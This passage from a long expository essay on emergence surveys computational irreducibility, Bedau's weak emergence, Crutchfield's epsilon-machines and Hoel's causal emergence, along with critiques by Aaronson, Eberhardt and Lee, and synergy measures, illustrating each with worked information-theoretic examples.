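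A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be efficiently translated into it. Researchers at first assumed that rule 110 needed exponentially many steps to imitate a Turing machine, which would have made the translation inefficient. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then showed that polynomially many steps are enough, which implies that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. A dramatic shortcut for rule 110 would therefore give a dramatic shortcut for every problem in P. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) concludes that no such shortcut is possible unless P equals NC. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, because decades of effort have failed to find such shortcuts for many problems in P.

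This is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that every step is necessary. Nobody has proved that P and NC differ, and even if they do, more modest savings could exist. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* considers simple models of a gas whose particles hop around a grid, and shows, under a similar unproved assumption, that no parallel method can predict t steps in much less than the square root of t rounds. That leaves open the possibility of predicting a million steps in about a thousand rounds. P-completeness also holds for automata that take more steps than necessary. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) gives a recipe for automata that take, say, n² steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. Predicting them is P-complete, yet for a row that encodes a machine, one could run the machine itself and skip nearly all the automaton's steps.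 *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes beyond the theorems when it infers from rule 110's universality that one must simulate each step "without shortcuts".

### Determinism without foresight

The philosopher Philippe Huneman uses this kind of result to argue that a fully determined process can be objectively unpredictable. In *Emergence Made Ontological?* (2008), he calls a process emergent if its simulation is incompressible, meaning that no shorter computation reaches the same state. Kolmogorov's incompressibility, by contrast, concerns the length of a program rather than its running time. A long run of rule 110 has a short description, namely the rule, the starting row and the number of steps, but finding its final state may still take a great deal of computing.

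Huneman's evidence comes from Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, who studied collections of identical small machines. At each step a global rule counts how many machines are in each state and sends them all the same signal, 0 or 1. Some global rules single out no particular state, for example "send 0 if all states are equally common, and otherwise 1". Buss and his colleagues showed that a computer can predict the collection's behaviour in polynomial time under these rules. Under the others, prediction is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists think that the hardest of those problems have no polynomial-time solution. Huneman takes this to be a real difference between two groups of systems that would remain even for a mind of unlimited ability. The difference rests on another unproved assumption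 about complexity classes.

*Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution* (Huneman, 2012) adds that the kind of larger-scale behaviour a system will show can be predictable even when its details are not. Researchers who study complex systems run a simulation many times with different settings, then forecast what sort of outcome new settings will give.

Bedau gives a good example of such a forecast from Norman Packard's model of evolution, in which simulated agents search a grid for food and their genes determine how they respond to what is nearby. When the mutation rate was fixed, populations did best at rates just under a threshold between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Far below it, the population stuck with one strategy, and well above it, mutation disrupted the genes. Bedau and Robert Seymour then gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate, and selection pushed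 the rates down to the threshold. When the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, the population fared much worse and mutation rates rose, but both later returned to their earlier levels. Nobody derived this pattern from the rules for individual agents, but after seeing it in many runs, one can expect it in the next run without following a single agent.

Huneman also asks whether simulated evolution can produce the kind of emergence found in the fossil record of the last 540 million years or so, in which new forms kept appearing. If the incompressibility account is right, a deterministic system can produce novelties that nobody could foresee, but it won't necessarily keep producing them. The R pentomino's behaviour in Life is unforeseeable, yet it does nothing new after 1,103 steps. How much complexity a fixed rule can add is a separate question, which other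 theorems address.

### Predictable from further away

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) tested whether an irreducible microscopic rule prevents any prediction about a system. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of N, gave each block a single value, and searched for a new rule for the blocks that matched the old one exactly. They used Carroll and Parola's sense of an exact match, so for any starting row, grouping the cells and then running the new rule for one step had to give the same result as running the old rule for N steps and then grouping.

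Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules and found at least one coarse-graining for 240 of them. The other sixteen were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and live-dead reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they lacked the computing power to find one for these.

Many of the 240 rules are simple to begin with, and some of the coarse versions are as complicated as the originals, so 240 is not the number of irreducible rules that turned out to be predictable. One coarse version of rule 110, which uses blocks of six cells, only cuts the number of block states from 64 to 63. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that the two physicists regarded as proven irreducible, which they inferred from its universality. It does have a predictable coarse-graining, but a trivial one. A block counts as "on" only when it has the sequence dead, live,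 dead, live, dead, and rule 110 never produces that sequence, so every block is off from the first step onward.

Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns. But if we group its cells into blocks of three and count a block as on only when all three cells are live, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell is on at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are on now. We can therefore use rule 128 to predict exactly how a large live region of rule 146 shrinks from its edges. If we start from a random row with half its cells live, only one block in 512 is still on after one step of rule 128, so there is soon nothing left to predict at the level of blocks. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

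Israeli and Goldenfeld still settled the question of principle by constructing an automaton whose cells each have two components, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. Someone who ignores the first component can easily predict the second. Goldenfeld told the American Physical Society (APS) that "computational irreducibility is not the right way to measure complexity." In a follow-up paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has some coarse-graining at a large enough scale, though rule 110 suggests that not all of them will be informative.

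This doesn't undermine Bedau's definition, because the definition applies to one macrostate at a time. A single run can have some macrostates that only simulation will reveal and others that a simple rule predicts. An irreducible microscopic rule therefore doesn't imply emergence at every larger scale, so anyone who calls a traffic jam or a market crash weakly emergent has to argue for that feature specifically.

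### Objections to the definition

One complaint is that the definition covers any messy computation. For all anyone knows, simulation is the only way to find out whether the R pentomino has an even number of live cells at step 777, which would make that fact weakly emergent. Bedau accepts this. He intends weak emergence to be common and leaves it to scientists to pick out the interesting cases.

Others want a narrower definition. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds the condition that the macrostate must be compressible, meaning that it can be described much more briefly than by listing its details. Huneman worries that an automaton computing a random string of digits would count as emergent, and replies that one can sort incompressible processes by the structures a filter reveals in them, such as the wandering defects of rule 18, which purely random processes lack. These repairs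 seem sensible, but they concede that the need for simulation captures only how hard a pattern is to foresee. People who call a flock or a traffic jam emergent usually mean that it is also orderly.

It is also unclear how much the definition depends on an observer. Zwirn separates two parts of emergence. The need to go through the intermediate steps is a feature of the process itself, but surprise at the result depends on the observer. A being that could run thousands of steps in its head would not find Langton's ant surprising, but it would still have to run them. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility rules out only prediction that covers all cases, extends over unlimited time or is perfectly precise. Scientists never predict to that standard, and by that test every natural phenomenon would be emergent. If the standard is lower, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction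 fails, and someone has to choose the standard.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers emergence directly from irreducibility. It is less serious for Bedau, because naming a macrostate already fixes the precision. For example, whether the R pentomino grows forever is a yes-or-no question. People choose which macrostates to ask about, but whether a shortcut exists for a given macrostate does not depend on them. Crutchfield instead makes the observer's model part of the theory.

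In the 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, objects to people calling intelligence emergent as if that explained it. If emergence only means that something arises from the interaction of parts, everything larger than a quark is emergent. Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word from such sentences, or replacing it with "magical", and asking whether they have lost any information. For example, "intelligence is an emergent product of neurons" allows no predictions beyond those of "intelligence is a product of neurons". Yudkowsky accepts saying that one thing emerges from another when a specific mechanism follows.

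Bedau's definition excludes behaviour that can be predicted without simulation, such as the path of a lone glider, the number of dividing bacteria, or any later state of rule 90. Huneman gives the example of a row of alternating live and dead cells that all switch at every step. The row at step n depends only on whether n is odd or even, although a loose definition would count the pattern as emergent because no single cell has it. Complexity theorists still sort automata by whether they can be predicted without full simulation. An automaton is "freezing" if its cells can change in only one direction, for example from dead to live. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) notes that every one-dimensional freezing automaton is easy to predict, then proves that predicting a simple freezing majority-vote rule becomes P-complete when the rule is extended to two dimensions by a construction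 modelled on fungi.

Yudkowsky's deletion test therefore gives a different result here. Deleting "weakly emergent" from "the R pentomino's final size is weakly emergent" removes the claim that no shortcut exists, which anybody could refute by finding one. But that claim does not explain the final size, since only the run does. Nobody has derived intelligence from a simulation of neurons or shown that there is no quicker way to derive it, so calling it weakly emergent is at best a conjecture. Bedau says that even good evidence that consciousness is weakly emergent would not dissolve all the philosophical puzzles about it.

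## Discovery as a change of model in Crutchfield's theory

Bedau's definition applies to a macrostate that somebody has already named. Anyone with the concept of a glider can ask how many gliders the R pentomino will send out, but a list of live and dead cells does not supply the concept. In the essay *Is Anything Ever New?*, Crutchfield (1994) asks how scientists, or animals that have to predict their surroundings, can discover anything new if they can only describe it in the language they already have. The philosopher Jerry Fodor posed a similar puzzle about learning concepts. *The Calculi of Emergence*, the essay's technical companion, tries to answer Crutchfield's question with a mathematical procedure.

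The puzzle comes up in ordinary laboratory work, when a scientist with a table of measurements wants a small model that makes few errors. Neither aim is enough alone, because the smallest model ignores the data and the model with no errors is the table itself. A common compromise is to minimise the sum of the model's size and its error, but the size depends on the language in which the model is written. Astronomers who used only circles needed several to describe a planet's path, whereas Kepler needed one ellipse. *Between order and chaos* (Crutchfield, 2011) describes the same problem in fitting equations to a chaotic signal. If the scientist guesses the right type of equation, the rest is routine estimation, but a wrong guess gives hardly any clue about what to try next.

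Crutchfield's proposal is that a wrong language does leave one clue, which is that the best model keeps growing as the data improve.

### Three notions of emergence

Crutchfield separates three things that people mean by emergence:

- Something new appears.
- An observer recognises a pattern in what a system does.
- In intrinsic emergence, the system itself makes use of the pattern, as traders do with prices.

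Defining emergence as the appearance of something new has almost no content, since nearly any system that changes would qualify. Pattern formation is a more definite notion, but the pattern is new only to an observer, as is also the case with chaos. For example, a particle that moves randomly over a plane while avoiding its earlier path leaves a trail that looks much the same at every magnification, but only an analyst notices the resemblance.

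Crutchfield thinks that only intrinsic emergence is well defined. If a pattern is new only to an outside observer, the observer's recognition of it is another pattern that needs its own observer, and so on without end. He therefore puts the observers inside the system. He imagines a universe of agents with sensors and limited memory, each trying to predict surroundings that consist of the other agents. An agent's model of its surroundings can be implicit in how it responds, in which case the designer of the universe would have to infer the model from the agent's behaviour.

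Emergence then occurs when a process starts to handle information in a more powerful way than before. Applying this definition requires a method for measuring the computation in a process, whether or not anyone finds that computation useful.

### Causal states

Suppose an agent receives a stream of 0s and 1s and wants to predict what comes next. Two histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A causal state is a class of equivalent histories. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's epsilon-machine. The epsilon stands for the limited precision of the agent's measurements.

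Two numbers summarise the machine. The entropy rate, h, is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains for someone who knows the whole past. The statistical complexity, C, is the memory, in bits, that the agent needs in order to keep track of the current causal state:

```
h = sum over states s of P(s) × (entropy of the next symbol, given s)
C = sum over states s of −P(s) × log₂ P(s)
```

For a fair coin, past tosses make no difference to future ones, so there is one causal state, h is 1 bit and C is 0. For a stream that alternates between 0 and 1, there are two states, h is 0 and C is 1 bit.

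Crutchfield's standard example is the golden mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states:

| State | Last symbol | Chance of 0 next | Chance of 1 next | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The shares follow from the other columns. The process enters b only from a, on half of its visits to a, so it spends half as much time in b as in a. The next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty in a and none in b, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit. The statistical complexity is 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585, or about 0.92 bits.

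Only some of those 0.92 bits help the agent predict the future. The predictive information, E, is the mutual information between the past and the future. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give the relation C = E + h for processes in which only the present state matters. For the golden mean process, E is therefore about 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25 bits. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) lists E as 0.92 bits, which looks like a slip, since *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) also puts E well below C for this process.

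No way of sorting histories predicts better than causal states, and any other way that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. This is because a scheme that predicts as well as causal states do cannot put two histories that give different probabilities for the future in the same class. Each of its classes therefore lies inside a single causal state (apart from histories of probability zero), so the scheme must be either the causal states themselves or a finer division of them, which takes more memory.

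Statistical complexity also differs from Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest program for a long run of the golden mean process grows by about 2/3 bit per symbol, and nearly all of that growth encodes the results of coin tosses. Statistical complexity leaves the tosses out, so it measures structure beyond randomness. Crutchfield accepts that this makes it a relative measure, which assumes a supply of random bits that it does not count. Researchers once hoped for a single measure of complexity, but according to Sloot, Quax and Gu, in *Natural Information Processing*, they now look for one that suits the question at hand.

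### When the model keeps growing

An agent has to work out the causal states from data alone. Crutchfield describes this as a climb through levels. The bottom level is the data stream, which is a perfect but useless record. The next is a tree of all the sequences that occur, up to some length. For the golden mean process, the tree has 144 branches at length 10 and 17,711 at length 20. By merging the parts of the tree that have the same futures, the agent reaches the level of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. The golden mean process's machine has two states, however long the sequences become.

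Sometimes finite automata keep growing too. The general procedure has five steps:

1. Take the data as the first model.
2. Group the parts of the current model that have the same futures, and make each group a state in a model one level up.
3. Refine the new model with more data and longer sequences, and watch its size.
4. If the size grows without limit, return to step 2 and move up another level.
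5. If the size settles, stop.

A model class is a family of models with the same kind of memory. Finite automata are one class, and machines with a counter or a stack belong to others. Crutchfield calls a change of model class, the jump from step 4 back to step 2, an "innovation". Unlike an innovation in the biologist's sense, it doesn't have to spread or succeed. An epsilon-machine is then fully defined as the smallest model in the least powerful class that gives a finite description.

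No finite amount of data can show that a model would grow forever. For instance, a model of a process that repeats every 1,024 symbols can grow steadily until it has 1,024 states and then stop. Crutchfield's agents have limited memory, so an agent has to change its model class when its model approaches that limit, whether or not the growth would eventually have stopped. If it doesn't, some lawful feature of its surroundings will always look random to it. That may do no harm, since, as Crutchfield remarks, houseflies and humans live in the same environment.

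### A source that needs a counter

One example is a source with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it moves to A or B with equal probability, whichever state it is in. The agent cannot see the states. It sees a 0 when the source goes from B to A, and a 1 when the source makes any of the three other moves.

A 0 always leaves the source in A, and every move from A produces a 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. The golden mean process forbids exactly the same thing, but the probabilities here are harder to learn. Right after a 0, the agent knows that the source is in A. After one more symbol, which has to be a 1, A and B are equally likely. The next symbol is 0 only if the source is in B and then moves to A, which has a probability of 1/4. If the agent sees a second 1 instead, the move from B to A has not happened, and B becomes twice as likely as A. After n consecutive 1s, B is n times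 as likely as A, and the probability of a 0 is

```
n / (2(n + 1))     that is, 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5, ...
```

These probabilities approach 1/2 but never reach it. Each value of n gives a different prediction and is therefore a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many causal states. An agent that builds better and better finite automata adds one state to a chain each time and never finishes.

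The solution is to replace the chain with a machine that has one state and a counter. The counter returns to zero when a 0 arrives and goes up by one when a 1 arrives, and the formula above turns the count into a prediction. The description is now finite, although the counter needs more and more digits during a long run of 1s. Even with a complete diagram of A and B, the agent would still have to count, because it cannot see which state the source is in.

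Crutchfield derived this source from the logistic map, a simple equation that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). An instrument that reports whether x is above 1/2 produces a stream exactly like tosses of a fair coin, with one causal state. If the instrument's threshold is instead about 0.854, and it records 0 above and 1 below, the same equation produces the stream that needs a counter, so the infinite number of states comes from the instrument. Crutchfield infers that evolution should favour good sense organs, since poor ones can make a simple environment look endlessly complicated.

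The change of model class is less pressing than this example makes it look. There are infinitely many causal states, but the stream is rarely in the later ones. Crutchfield's state probabilities, (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺², give a statistical complexity of about 2.71 bits and an entropy rate of about 0.68 bits per symbol. The stream is in the middle of a run of ten or more 1s only about 0.6% of the time. An agent whose memory is limited in bits could lump all those cases together, predict almost perfectly and never run out of room. The agent is under pressure to invent a counter only if its limit is on the number of states.

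### The onset of chaos

The general form of the logistic map takes x to rx(1 − x), where r is a fixed number up to 4. The agent records 1 when x is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. At moderate values of r, x settles into a repeating cycle. As r increases, the length of the cycle doubles repeatedly, at ever closer values of r that converge on about 3.57, where chaos begins. To model a cycle of 64 steps, the agent needs at most 64 causal states, or 6 bits of memory. At the onset of chaos, the number of states has no limit.

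Crutchfield's reconstruction at that point gave an automaton with 47 states, and longer sequences gave still larger ones. Most of the 47 states lay on chains without branches. When he replaced each chain by the string of symbols along it, the branching points turned out to have a regular arrangement, and the strings between them included 1010 and 1011, then 10111010 and 10111011. Each pair of strings is built from the pair before. A finite machine with two registers, A and B, can produce them all. At each round, A's new contents are two copies of B, and B's new contents are B followed by A. In symbols, A → BB and B → BA:

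```
round   A           B
0       0           1
1       11          10
2       1010        1011
3       10111011    10111010
```

The registers always differ only in their last symbol, and their length doubles each round. Crutchfield also gives an equivalent machine that emits one symbol at a time and keeps its memory in a nested stack, where it can normally reach only the top item. The memory is unlimited, but its organisation makes the machine less powerful than a Turing machine. Identifying this kind of memory gives more information about the logistic map at this point than knowing only that its finite automata grow forever.

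The drawback of keeping to finite automata is visible in the sequence itself, which begins 1011101010111011. The string 101 is followed by 1 in some places and by 0 in others, and an agent that remembers only three symbols would attribute the difference to chance. Yet the entropy rate is zero, and someone with the register machine can predict every symbol.

The circle map, a model of two coupled oscillators, gives a similar result for another route to chaos. When the ratio of the oscillators' frequencies is the golden mean, the map's automata also grow without limit at the onset of chaos. The rules A → AB and B → A then give a finite machine, whose register A holds 1, 10, 101, 10110 and 10110101 in turn.

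In both maps, statistical complexity is greatest at the border between order and chaos. In the early 1990s some researchers proposed that living or computing systems evolve towards this "edge of chaos". Crutchfield rejects the generalisation, using the hidden source as a counterexample. The source produces 0.68 bits of new uncertainty per symbol, far from the border, yet still needs unlimited memory. He adds that natural language must stay well away from the border, since it could carry no information at zero entropy.

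### The step that the procedure leaves open

Grouping states does not complete the jump to a new model class. For the hidden source, it reveals a chain in which every state leads either back to the start or on to the next state, but somebody still has to think of a counter. For the logistic map, it reveals a regular arrangement of branching points, but somebody still has to think of two registers that rewrite each other. For elementary rule 18, the cellular automaton whose wandering defects Crutchfield's filter reveals, somebody has to think of treating the defects as particles, which gives a finite description. In the rule's background, every other cell is dead and the rest are random, and a defect is a place where two stretches of background are out of step. Rule 54 has several kinds of particle with complicated collisions, so even a particle description may not be finite, and it was unclear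 in 1994 what the next level would be.

Crutchfield concedes that the jump must always contain some "undetermined discovery", because nobody has a complete and ordered list of the basic elements of computation. But he found each new element "quite straightforward" to identify, and he regards the undetermined part as small.

That is hard to accept, because the original question was about the undetermined step. The person who recognised that a chain of states could become a counter already knew about counters from automata theory, which had supplied counters, stacks and string rules long before anyone applied them to the logistic map. An agent whose language couldn't express counting would have a long chain and no idea how to shorten it. From the procedure, the agent can learn when its language is inadequate and where to look for the missing regularity, but it doesn't get the new language.

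Crutchfield's best defence is that the rest can be trial and error. Grouping narrows the search, and what an agent can try depends on its own structure and on how that structure can change. This defence is plausible for evolving agents, because a mutation can give an organism a new mechanism that nobody has described, and in Crutchfield's theory a model can consist only of behaviour. It is less satisfying for scientists, who have to write the new model down. In both cases the agent searches among mechanisms it could already build, so the result is new to the agent but still covered by some possible description.

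Stopping at the first class that works also raises a difficulty. Some model classes contain others, but in many pairs neither class contains the other, so there is no single order in which to try them. Two agents that try the classes in different orders could stop at different finite models of the same process.

In all of the examples, a scientist outside the system does the modelling, so by Crutchfield's own classification they are cases of pattern formation. His proposed next step is to put the procedure inside the agents and let them change model class as they interact. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, this line of work did not supply a clear definition or a quantitative theory of emergence. This is a little harsh, since Crutchfield does define emergence as the appearance of a more powerful level of computation. But he gives no single number for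 it, and argues that none could work, because the model classes are not in a single order.

### Emergence as more efficient prediction

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who developed the theory of causal states with Crutchfield, later proposed a definition that yields a number and does not require a change of model class. It starts from a question physicists have long disagreed about, which is whether quantities such as a gas's temperature and pressure are objective or only express our ignorance of its molecules. Shalizi and Moore point out that if entropy were merely ignorance, an ice cube would melt when someone became ignorant enough about it.

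In their answer, the observer chooses the original measurements, and the dynamics alone then determine the causal states. Good macrostates are those that coincide with their own causal states. If the current measurements don't predict future ones as well as possible, the observer has to remember more of the past or find another variable to measure. For example, the response of a piece of iron to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to before. An observer who measures only the present field needs the iron's history to predict the response, but one who also measures its magnetisation does not.

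One description then emerges from another, in Shalizi and Moore's sense, if it is a coarse-graining of the other and is more efficient to predict. Efficiency is E/C, the fraction of the stored information that tells anything about the future. It is at most 1, and for the golden mean process it is about 0.25/0.92, or 0.27. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, only the internal energy fluctuates:

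| Description | Time step | C (bits) | h (bits per step) | E (bits) | E/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 1 millisecond | 33.3 | 4.4 | 28.9 | 0.87 |
| State of all the atoms | 1 nanosecond | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 |

The comparison understates the difference because the time steps are unequal. With a time step of one nanosecond, the efficiency for the internal energy would be almost 1, and with a time step of one millisecond, the efficiency for the atoms would be almost 0. Thermodynamics therefore emerges from the motion of the atoms. Some coarse-grainings are less efficient than the original description. Crutchfield calls this "submergence".

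Shalizi distinguishes emergence from self-organisation. In *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, Shalizi says that a system organises itself when its statistical complexity rises without an outside cause. Emergence in Shalizi's sense compares two descriptions of one system, so it doesn't require change over time. It also differs from weak emergence, since physicists can calculate the average behaviour of a gas without simulating its atoms. *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012) calls the relation between Shalizi's emergence and strong emergence unclear, but a coarse-graining is by definition a function of the finer states, so anyone who knew those states completely could work out the coarse ones, which rules out strong emergence in Broad's or Chalmers's sense.

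The definition has the awkward consequence that nothing can emerge from the complete state of a closed system that follows exact rules. Each state fixes the next, so the entropy rate is zero, E equals C, and the efficiency is already 1, which no coarse-graining can exceed. The argon atoms score only 0.5 because a description in a finite number of bits has to round off their positions and speeds, and collisions magnify the rounding errors. So gliders do not emerge, in this sense, from the complete state of a closed Life board. They might emerge for someone who sees only a patch of the board and cannot tell what is about to come in from outside.

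## Measuring emergence with information theory

Shalizi's ratio measures how efficiently a description predicts. Other researchers have proposed measures that require different inputs. Some require the probabilities of a system moving between its states, some recordings of its parts, and one only a long string of data.

### Effective information

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, working with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed that a larger scale emerges when causes fix their effects more tightly there than among the details. Hoel developed the idea in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016). The measure is effective information, the number of bits by which knowing a system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state, when someone sets the present state at random. The calculation has three steps:

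1. List the states and the probability of moving from each one to each of the others.
2. Set the system to every state equally often, including states it would rarely reach if left alone, and work out how often each next state follows.
3. Take the entropy of the next state and subtract the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows the starting state.

Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 lead to one another or to themselves at random, and state 4 stays put:

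```
          to 1   to 2   to 3   to 4
from 1    1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 2    1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 3    1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 4     0      0      0      1
```

If someone sets the system to each of its four states equally often, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing that the system started in 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely outcomes, or 1.585 bits, and knowing that it started in 4 leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

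We can now group states 1 to 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If we set the system to A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the starting state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel searches all possible groupings for the one with the most effective information. If a coarse grouping has more than the original states, Hoel calls the gain causal emergence. In this example, the gain is 0.19 bits.

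The gain is possible because effective information is the product of two factors. The first is log₂ n, where n is the number of states, so a system with more states can score higher. The second, effectiveness, is determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is 1 when every state has only one possible successor and 0 when the successor is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states come up equally often and 1 when every state leads to the same one. The four-state chain has a determinism of 0.41 and no degeneracy, which gives 0.41 × 2 = 0.81 bits. Grouping halves log₂ n to 1 but raises effectiveness to 1, so the product rises to 1 bit.

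### Where the extra bits come from

In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the gain "a normalization issue". The two scores come from different experiments. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, whereas setting A and B equally often puts it in A half the time. The gain vanishes if the starting frequencies match. Both scales have 0.81 bits when the system starts in A three quarters of the time, and both have 1 bit when it starts in states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and in state 4 half the time. In general, the fine state determines the group, so with matching frequencies the group is never the better predictor.

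The size of the gain also depends on this choice. Hoel considers chains with any number of states, in which all the states but the last shuffle among themselves. The fine scale scores 0.54 bits with eight states and about 0.01 with a thousand, while grouping the states into two, the shuffling states and the last one, always gives 1 bit. The fine-scale score falls only because setting the states uniformly puts the thousand-state system into its last state one time in a thousand.

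In reply, Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, argues that each scale needs its own experiment. People test a light switch by comparing up with down, without weighting the two positions by the number of atoms involved. *Causal Geometry* (2020) goes further and treats the best causal model of a system as a match between the system's behaviour and the interventions an experimenter can make. On that reading, though, a gain in effective information partly reflects which interventions are available to the experimenter. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which defends the theory, found gains in every condition it tested except one. The exception was overall effective information calculated with the frequencies that the system itself produces.

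Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise two further problems. The first is that the theory can merge states that do different things, as in this chain:

```
          to 1   to 2   to 3
from 1    0.7    0.1    0.2
from 2    0.4    0.5    0.1
from 3     0      0      1
```

The effective information is 0.6787 bits when the three states are kept separate and 0.6788 bits when states 1 and 2 are merged, so under Hoel's theory they should be merged. But state 1 leads to state 3 twice as often as state 2 does, so the effect of setting the merged state depends on which of the two is actually set. Hoel's definition averages the two equally. Eberhardt and Lee compare the merged state to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid with different effects on heart disease.

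The second problem they raise is that whether emergence occurs can depend on the time step someone chooses. They give a three-state chain in which the theory merges two states when applied over one step but keeps all three separate when applied over two. The merged description is still accurate over two steps, and only its ranking changes.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, asks whether the proposal is really about causation and emergence. He concludes that it supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what investigators know and how they describe a system. The calculations above favour this reading, since the coarse description of the four-state chain gives no information about the future that the fine one lacks.

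### The second version of the theory

Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) drops the factor log₂ n and uses effectiveness alone. In the four-state chain, effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 1 when states 1 to 3 merge, a gain of 0.59. The new version also detects emergence in cases that the old one missed. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and the system shuffles at random within whichever block it is in. Effective information is 1 bit at either scale, so there is no emergence under the old theory, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1 when each block is merged into one state.

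Hoel's new method also follows a path of successive groupings, from the finest scale to the coarsest useful one, instead of looking for a single best scale. It measures how much effectiveness each step adds. "Emergent complexity" is the entropy of the steps' shares of the total gain, so it is low when a few steps contribute most of the gain and high when many contribute. The change is meant to soften the conflict with Kim's exclusion argument, because the larger scale now adds to the smaller one as a cause instead of displacing it. The results are not yet settled, since the emergent complexity of one example system is 2.07 bits in the preprint and 2.56 in the published version.

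*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method to all paths at once. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and a grouping counts only if it is more effective than every finer grouping beneath it. In a five-state example with one source, a cycle of two states and two sinks, only 5 of the 52 groupings meet this condition, and the one that separates source, cycle and sinks contributes most. Jansma and Hoel also construct systems in which exactly one coarse grouping out of 877 contributes anything.

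They write that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. Hoel is right that gains now appear even when the starting frequencies match across scales, but this doesn't remove Aaronson's objection. Effectiveness is the mutual information between present and next state divided by log₂ n. With matching frequencies, the four-state chain has 0.81 bits at both scales, and its effectiveness goes from 0.81/2 = 0.41 to 0.81/1 = 0.81. The whole gain comes from dividing by a smaller number. The coarse scale gives the same information in a more compact description. That compactness is worth measuring, but the measure is close to Shalizi's efficiency and we learn little about causes from it.

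Hoel answers the objection about merging unlike states by discarding groupings that behave inconsistently with the fine scale. Jansma and Hoel leave out this check because, they report, it made no significant difference to their results. It would matter for Eberhardt and Lee's first chain, where merging states 1 and 2 without the check raises the effectiveness from 0.43 to 0.68, a much bigger gain than the 0.0001 bits under the old version.

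Hoel concedes that causal emergence vanishes if the finest scale has no randomness and no two states lead to the same next state. Most scientific models don't meet both conditions, and neither does the Game of Life, where many boards lead to the same empty one. But if the uncertainty in scientific models only reflects what they leave out, the amount of causal emergence they show depends on how much detail the modeller included.

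### Synergy

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues take a different approach in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). They ask whether a whole predicts its own future in a way that its parts, taken one at a time, do not. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues review the approach in *Greater than the parts* (2022).

One way to measure emergence relies on splitting up mutual information. Two sources can carry the same information about a target (redundancy), one source can carry information that the other lacks (unique information), or the information can be available only from both together (synergy). For example, toss two fair coins and let the target be whether they match. Either coin alone gives 0 bits about the target, and both together give 1 bit, which is all synergy.

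The same thing can happen over time. Imagine two switches that flip at random at every step, except that a matching pair always stays matching and a mismatched pair stays mismatched. Let V be whether they match. V predicts its own next value perfectly, while neither switch alone predicts it at all. The test quantity Ψ (psi) captures the difference:

```
Ψ = (information that V now gives about V later)
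    − (sum, over the parts, of the information
       that each part now gives about V later)
```

For the two switches, with all four combinations equally likely, Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

A positive Ψ is enough to establish synergy. V depends only on the parts, so it cannot carry information about the future that the parts jointly lack. If V still gives more information than the parts do taken separately, the excess must come from their combination.

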